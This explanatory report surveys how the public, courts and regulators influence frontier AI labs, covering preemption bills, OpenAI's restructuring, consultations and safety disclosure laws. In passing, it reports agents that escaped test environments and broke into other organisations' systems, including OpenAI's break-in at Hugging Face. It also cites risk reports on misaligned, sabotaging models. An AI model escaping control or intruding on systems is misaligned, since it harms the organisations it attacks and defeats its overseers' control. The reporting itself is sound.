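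The bargaining over whether federal law should override state AI laws has so far moved in the states' favor. In June 2026 a House draft offered federal safety rules in return for a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

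On November 19, just after the election, Trahan published an outline that would instead let state laws survive if they protected people more than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Obernolte has not agreed to the change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that Trahan may go ahead without him. The election is the most likely reason she can do so, though the summer's incidents had already weakened the case for a lenient bill. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 they would normally need to pass her version.

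### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check the labs' models, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to block a model. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

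Critics mainly complained that almost nobody could use this power. According to Wiblin, Commerce would also have to prove that no milder measure would work, and any order would expire after 45 days. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, noticed that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The evaluators could certify themselves, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

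The draft would also have overridden the central parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Critics disagree about whether it would have stopped a state from halting a model. Hashim thinks it would. Wiblin points out that the relevant clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep that power under the text as written, though he thinks the drafters meant to take it away. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate," as Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted. The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

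Bullock, one of the critics, also gave the best defence of the draft. He called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered, and preferred its rules on auditors' access to those in the FRONTIER Act. A president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse an emergency power to shut models down, so even someone who cares about safety might want to limit that power (thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon had banned the company in February and the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But distrust of one president doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

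Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He defended the damage thresholds as copies of California's. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model's use inside a lab, which even the blogger thezvi, one of the harshest critics, called a big improvement. But thezvi objected that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen far below the damage thresholds (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

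No rewritten text seems to have become public by early December. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes broad preemption. AP reported on December 4, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that members of Congress still hadn't agreed on whether to override state laws at all.

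Outside critics therefore quickly won a promise that Anthropic probably would not have made if the draft had stayed confidential. If the next version lets a state stop a model, they will also have won a substantive change.

### Have the labs captured the lawmakers?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to Amodei's essay with the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was asking for too much regulation. He said the company's lobbyists want the rules to start at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that the lower threshold would cover many start-ups. He called this obvious regulatory capture (OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*).

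Sacks was using the term in its classic sense, in which established companies support strict rules to keep competitors out. Researchers now use it more broadly, to include lobbying for weaker rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a good law that companies lobbied for doesn't count. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for the paper with experts on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the US and Europe. They approached nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

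Experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions lawmakers consider, in 15 interviews. They named ordinary lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy. They mainly feared weak rules or no rules. Only three mentioned the charge Sacks later made, that companies use regulation to hold back competitors.

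The study records opinions, so it can't show that any of these methods worked. But the interviews took place before any of these bills passed, so the experts' predictions can fairly be checked against what happened. Their predictions about agenda-setting have held up best. Experts had worried that the labs' voluntary policies would become the model for regulation, and the California, New York and Illinois laws all rely on safety plans that the companies write themselves. A former congressional staffer predicted that large companies would try to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. Fernandez later described the Illinois law in very similar terms.

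The forecast was less accurate about money. Experts treated donations as important in only four interviews, but two years later the two main AI campaign groups had together raised over $200 million. The forecast also gave little indication of how far the industry would split. OpenAI and Anthropic backed an Illinois bill that a trade group representing Google opposed.

Whether any of this is capture depends on what the public interest required. Someone who thinks SB 1047 would have prevented a disaster will say that the companies captured California in 2024, while someone who thinks it would have driven out useful research will say that lobbying prevented a mistake. Wei and colleagues could not settle this either, because their experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Sacks's charge is hard to judge for the same reason. A low threshold would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals, but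 it would also make sense if developers were learning to build dangerous models with less computing power.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners got further against OpenAI with charity law, which is much older. A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is registered in Delaware and works in California, so the company needed both states' attorneys general to accept any major change to it.

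In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation and run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and do charitable work but lose control of the company. Two coalitions objected. EyesOnOpenAI, a group of more than 50 mostly Californian charities and foundations, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make sure the full value of the nonprofit's assets went to an independent charity. Not For Private Gain, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, in April 2025. It argued that no sum could make up for losing control, because the nonprofit was supposed to protect the public by controlling the technology.

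OpenAI gave way on control on May 5, 2025. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in charge after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The company completed the restructuring on October 28, once Bonta and Jennings had agreed not to object, and it accepted conditions in return:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
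- The nonprofit's safety committee keeps the power to halt a release.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes.
- Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors who didn't also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano became the second.

Critics think the public still lost a great deal. The old structure capped investors' profits, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and gave the nonprofit anything above the caps. OpenAI abolished the caps and gave the nonprofit 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises enough. The nonprofit's old claim could have been worth far more than its new stake if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders once imagined. Public Citizen also doubted that the nonprofit would restrain a company run by nearly the same directors. On matters other than safety and security, those directors may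 balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

This is still the best-documented case of public influence on a lab. OpenAI had published its plan, so the change of course is on record. It also had a financial reason not to change course, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. The coalitions' influence is harder to separate from that of the attorneys general, who are part of government and had started asking questions before most of the letters arrived. The coalitions probably didn't prompt the inquiries, but they gave the two offices legal arguments, testimony from former staff and evidence that people would notice a weak settlement.

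They won a procedural change, though an unusually strong one. The safety committee could already delay releases, and OpenAI can no longer quietly take that power away.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI led to the trial at which Zico Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice asked for a delay. Musk co-founded OpenAI, donated tens of millions of dollars to it and now owns a competitor. He sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded. In March 2025 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring but offered an early trial. A jury heard the case in spring 2026 and found in May that Musk had waited too long to sue, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

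Most people could not have brought Musk's case, since courts generally leave the enforcement of a charity's purpose to attorneys general and people with a special interest in the charity. But the public did benefit from the documents and testimony the case released. OpenAI also used the lawsuit to subpoena several of its nonprofit critics, including Encode, which had supported Musk's request to stop the restructuring, and it demanded Encode's communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and Encode denied taking his money. OpenAI may have had a fair legal reason to ask, but small groups have to pay lawyers to respond to subpoenas.

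A newer case goes much further than Musk's. According to thezvi, eight states have sued OpenAI and asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. They also want the court to bar OpenAI from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, until the company can ensure they share human values. If the court agreed, it would be making one of OpenAI's core decisions.

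### Europe's regulator

The European Union already has a regulator with the power that SB 1047's sponsors wanted. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules faced the same kind of lobbying as the American bills. The Commission's 2021 proposal barely dealt with general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added duties for them after ChatGPT appeared. France, Germany and Italy then pressed for self-regulation. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Another said that 77% of senior Commission members'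 registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Binding rules survived anyway, perhaps partly because an elected parliament had endorsed them.

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. No campaign seems to have prompted the investigations. European voters can't remove the Commission directly, but they have a few indirect ways to influence it. A business that builds on a lab's model can file a complaint, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a danger.

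The companies may have a good defence, because the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the exemption covers those incidents, the Commission could withdraw a finished model from sale but might have no power over the experiments that produced it. SB 1047 would have weakened that defence, because its duties would have applied before training began.

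## When labs ask the public for its views, do the answers bind them?

Labs sometimes ask the public for its views when no law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave, and Meta has held online discussions with several thousand. These exercises reach people who would never join a protest or read a bill. They count as public influence only if the company then does something it wouldn't otherwise have done.

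### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of written principles. During training, a model compares possible responses and picks the one that best fits a principle, and Claude learns from those choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public participation in technology, let members of the public draft their own constitution.

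For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The request to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on statements in Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own.

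The participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

The researchers then sorted voters into two groups by opinion. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement backed by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723, even though more than 80% of all participants supported it. The researchers chose the cut-off to produce 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. After merging and rewording, they had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's list, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules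 for the people, by the people* (2023).

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the method promising but warns that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because a statement needs support in both groups. But it protects only the groups the software finds. Members of a small religion, spread across both groups, could all vote against a statement and still not keep it out.

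Anthropic trained two research models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. They also left each model to resolve conflicts between principles, where many of the hard choices arise.

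When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. Its earlier constitution discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility, so the public's input probably did change the product. But Anthropic alone chose which ideas to adopt, and it didn't repeat the process for the constitution it published in January 2026. The political theorist Hélène Landemore says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote that one with help from Claude and some outside experts.

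### OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs

OpenAI began by paying others to design consultations. In May 2023, its nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). The suggested questions included when a model should criticise public figures and whether its default views should be those of a typical person in the user's country. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour, although the company said other matters, such as AI's economic impact, could also benefit from democratic oversight.

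The call for applications defined a democratic process as one in which a representative group would "ultimately decide on an outcome". It also said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions".

Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The ten winning teams tested different methods, so there was no single sample or result. One team found that 85% of its participants wanted any AI policy to be updated regularly. It also found that people trusted a process more if it combined AI with other steps, such as expert editing or a final vote, as Rappler reported.

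OpenAI mainly took methods from the programme. It set up a Collective Alignment team to design a process for using outside views in training. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

### The survey on the Model Spec

The new team's main exercise concerned the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third of them in the US. OpenAI showed each person between five and 20 prompts of its choosing, each with four possible responses. Participants ranked the responses, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer, but they didn't read the Model Spec itself.

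OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the document. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weak evidence that people agree with the Model Spec itself, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences, and that training may account for some of the agreement.

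OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model suggested rules and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy and product plans. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

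The document's most authoritative rules were also the least likely to change. OpenAI's page separates changes of principle from clarifications, which improve the wording where participants' wishes already fit the company's principles. One adopted change, reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), was a clarification that a model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, regardless of the topic or politician. If OpenAI already held that view, the survey affected the document's wording more than the company's policy.

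OpenAI refused one popular request and postponed another, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because this could allow manipulation on a very large scale. Participants ranked one response at a time, so they had little reason to consider that danger. OpenAI's objection was sensible, and it shows a weakness in the survey's design as much as in the participants' judgement.

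OpenAI already intended to allow erotica for consenting adults at some point, but it postponed a proposal to do so. Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" in October 2025, but the company delayed it twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web (2026). The survey had found broad support for the idea, but OpenAI gave that support less weight than the objections of people closer to the company. It may still have been right to shelve the feature.

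### What the labs left off the agenda

None of these exercises let participants decide whether to train a model, when to release it or how fast to develop the next one. The Collective Intelligence Project's own page on its *Alignment Assemblies* lists the timing of releases and the acceptable level of risk among the consequential decisions that a few people make for everyone else.

The Collective Intelligence Project came closest to giving the public a say in a core decision when it had members of the public vote on which AI risks developers should test for. This matters because labs usually choose their own tests, as Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* points out. But the project ran the exercise itself, and no lab had to adopt the results.

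Later exercises have reached more people or given them more time to think, but have come no closer to addressing these decisions. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. Landemore treats this as evidence that a lab could hold a global consultation quickly. A lab could, but asking customers how they use a product is also ordinary market research. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab gave representative groups from the US and India balanced briefings and had them discuss how AI agents should behave. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment as one way the company gets public feedback. No lab appears to have put a core decision to the public this year.

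Meanwhile, the labs are working out some of those decisions among themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies modelled it on the body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves, but without the government oversight that body needs to work.

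### Between consultation and control

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder by how much power they give people, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On the bottom three rungs, the people in charge manage or inform the public without listening to it. The other five, starting with consultation, can be applied to AI labs as follows.

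| Rung | What it would mean at a lab | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The lab asks for views and can ignore them | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
| Placation | Selected outsiders give advice, and the lab decides whether to take it | The commission that advised OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Partnership | The lab and a public body must agree | None known |
| Delegated power | A public body makes some decisions itself | None known |
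| Citizen control | A public body runs the lab | None known |

OpenAI appointed a small commission of advisers during its restructuring. In *The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission Report* (2025), the commission urged OpenAI's nonprofit to make decisions about AI transparent and to help "everyday people" take part in them.

Collective Constitutional AI is harder to classify. Participants had something close to delegated power within the experiment, because a formula turned their votes into principles and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But their role in the models Anthropic sold was only consultation.

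### Is consultation worth having?

Consultation has practical benefits even when the results aren't binding. Engineers have no special expertise in questions of values, such as whether a chatbot should discuss both sides of a political question. Participants in Anthropic's consultation also raised accessibility, which its staff had neglected. Ordinary people were not deeply divided, either. Huang and colleagues scored each statement from 0, when everyone who took a side took the same one, to 1, when they split evenly, and the median was 0.25.

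It was also reasonable to start small. In 2023 nobody knew whether a lab could train a working model on principles written by the public, and a company would have been reckless to promise to release one. That argument is weaker now that the experiment has worked. Yet Anthropic wrote its next constitution without a comparable process, and OpenAI's survey two years later had about as many participants and gave them no more power.

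Critics argue that consulting the public gives companies legitimacy without requiring them to give up power. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that OpenAI's grants for public consultation covered questions that labs find a nuisance but left out those central to the company's profits, such as who decides on releases and who gets the money. Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who criticised the idea that an assembly represents people simply by resembling them. Such an assembly can tell a company what the public might think, but the public hasn't authorised the assembly to decide anything and can't hold it to account afterwards.

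OpenAI's account of its survey gives the charge some support, because the company names greater legitimacy as a key goal. It also concedes that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. Seeking legitimacy isn't dishonest in itself. Farrell rejects the view that these projects are merely window dressing, having met many people who sincerely believe in them.

The charge is right about power but less convincing about how much legitimacy the labs have gained. Most American voters still want stricter rules, and there is little sign that legislators have accepted consultations as a substitute for them. The more immediate harm may be to participants, who can reasonably expect more from an exercise called "democratic" than from a customer survey.

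### What a binding version would need

The public's answers would bind a lab only if someone outside the lab chose the question, recruited the participants and briefed them. The lab would have to commit to following the result before seeing it, and someone would need the power to enforce that commitment. Outsiders would also need a way to check compliance, which even Anthropic's experiment lacked.

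Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* outlines one way to give labs a financial reason to follow the public's choice. A randomly selected council of citizens would choose a small set of model constitutions, and only companies that adopted one of them could win federal contracts. A lab could still avoid the requirement by giving up government work. The council would also decide only how models should behave, not whether or when to build them.

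An assembly of ordinary people couldn't sit in on every release decision, because these decisions may depend on secret test results and have to be made within days. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could instead set limits in advance and later review whether officials had acted legitimately. For example, a rule might bar Halden, the hypothetical lab, from releasing a model able to break into well-defended networks until an outside evaluator has tested the safeguards. The assembly would decide how much risk to accept, the evaluator would apply the rule, and a court could stop a release that broke it.

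*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes giving a citizens' assembly a say in how fast AI is developed. They argue that labs and governments would each prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race but don't trust their rivals to keep to one. Evaluators brought in by the labs can't provide that trust, particularly if they use the labs' own definitions of danger. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might be a more credible witness. But a witness can only report that a lab has broken its word, and a lab that expects to win the race may not care about being exposed.

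An assembly also needs authority from the wider public, or it would replace one small group of decision-makers with another. Ireland provided that authority through referendums. Its citizens' assemblies recommended allowing same-sex marriage and abortion, parliament put both questions to voters, and voters changed the constitution. One Project's *How to Make AI* cites Ireland in its case for assemblies with the authority to set binding goals, but the Irish assemblies only advised. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals from a citizens' convention unfiltered, then rejected or weakened many of them.

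A legislature could give an assembly's limits the force of law, as the Irish referendums did for recommendations on marriage and abortion. A lab could bind itself sooner. For example, the OpenAI Foundation could tell its safety committee, which can already halt a release, to apply limits set by an independent assembly and to publish its reasons whenever it departed from them. The foundation doesn't appear to have announced such a plan.

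## What do the labs disclose, and can outsiders rely on it?

A committee's published reasons are useful only if outsiders can compare them with what the lab actually did. Frontier labs already publish hundreds of pages about safety each year, mostly in four kinds of document:

- Safety frameworks set out which capabilities a lab considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.
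- System cards accompany individual models.
- Risk reports weigh the evidence for and against serious danger across a lab's models.
- Incident reports describe particular failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Risk reports are the newest kind of disclosure. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions, as very low but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report was 186 pages long and also covered automated research and biological and chemical weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

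*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists embarrassing admissions in Anthropic's August report, including that the company trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources once worked unmonitored and unrestricted. A company that cared only about appearances would have left these out.

Labs usually don't disclose what data they trained a model on, the full results of their tests, or how they use unreleased models internally. Some of this secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but it also means outsiders have to trust the lab's summary.

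### What the laws require

The law now requires some disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Their main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the two laws are similar because New York amended its own to match California's. In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models.

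| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What the regulator gets | A summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
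| Duty when the framework changes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) reproduce the two states' statutes. In both states, a lab must publish its report on a new model no later than it releases the model. In the report, the lab must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part, though a lab that involved none can say so. The lab may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what it redacted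 and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Both laws define a frontier model by computing power alone. If a lab builds an equally dangerous model with less computing power, it doesn't have to publish a report on that model. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definition, starting by January 2027.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It mostly requires an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so California's law may not have required OpenAI to report it. The public can't read the reports that labs do file, because California and New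 York exempt them from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the public more information. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $5 million an hour, so it could easily afford the fine. It might worry more about a public finding that it had broken the law.

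New York added a few requirements of its own. Before a large developer develops or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement naming its main owners. It must also help pay for the office that will administer the law. That office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can order further disclosures, which could fill gaps in the law without another vote of the legislature.

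By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had enforced SB 53 against a lab. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can bring a case. He is building his office's expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His known investigation of an AI company concerns sexualised images from xAI's chatbot, which has little to do with SB 53. The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore provide the first real test of any of these rules.

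### How much companies disclose

The broadest measurement of disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), predates all this. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices. Six, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't supply one, so the researchers collected what those companies had already made public.

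The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

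Some of the decline was real, however. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and then stopped. OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5, although an unknown part of these drops is due to the new indicators.

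A high score isn't a sign of safety. The index rewards a company for explaining how it licenses data as well as how it tests for danger, and IBM doesn't build frontier models. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. That makes the test results harder for outsiders to trust, because a score is weak evidence of what a model can do if the model has already seen the questions.

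*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks specific promises rather than general openness. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as having outsiders attack their models to find flaws and sharing information about risks with governments. Apple joined them a year later. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

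The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple managed 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives the figure as 22.9%, but 17% matches its scores for individual companies.)

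Only one of the commitments required companies to publish anything, so the scores don't show that companies broke half their promises. A company may protect its weights well without describing how. Some high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because half of them made no image or audio models and passed automatically. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since they may have been doing many of these things already. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment within about six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promises made a difference.

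Safety frameworks should be easier to judge, because labs write them for outsiders to read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

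These scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades to learn from accidents, while the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audits.

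Vague wording is a bigger problem than a low total score for outsiders trying to hold a lab to its word. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a lab promises only to avoid "severe" risk, it can nearly always claim to have kept its promise. Vague wording also makes it harder for California to use SB 53, which lets the state fine a lab for breaking its own framework.

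### Revisions that go unannounced

Labs also revise their frameworks, so a promise that people relied on last year may no longer be there. Anyone can find the change by comparing two long documents line by line, but most people depend on the company's own account, such as a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much these accounts leave out.

Zhu collected every available public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would know about it. Three real examples show the possible answers.

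| Company | What changed | What its account told readers | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | It would no longer rule out releasing a high-risk model, if safeguards reduced the risk | The old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft | It would discuss improving its framework every 12 months instead of every six | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | It dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, leaving a weaker clause | Nothing | Silent |

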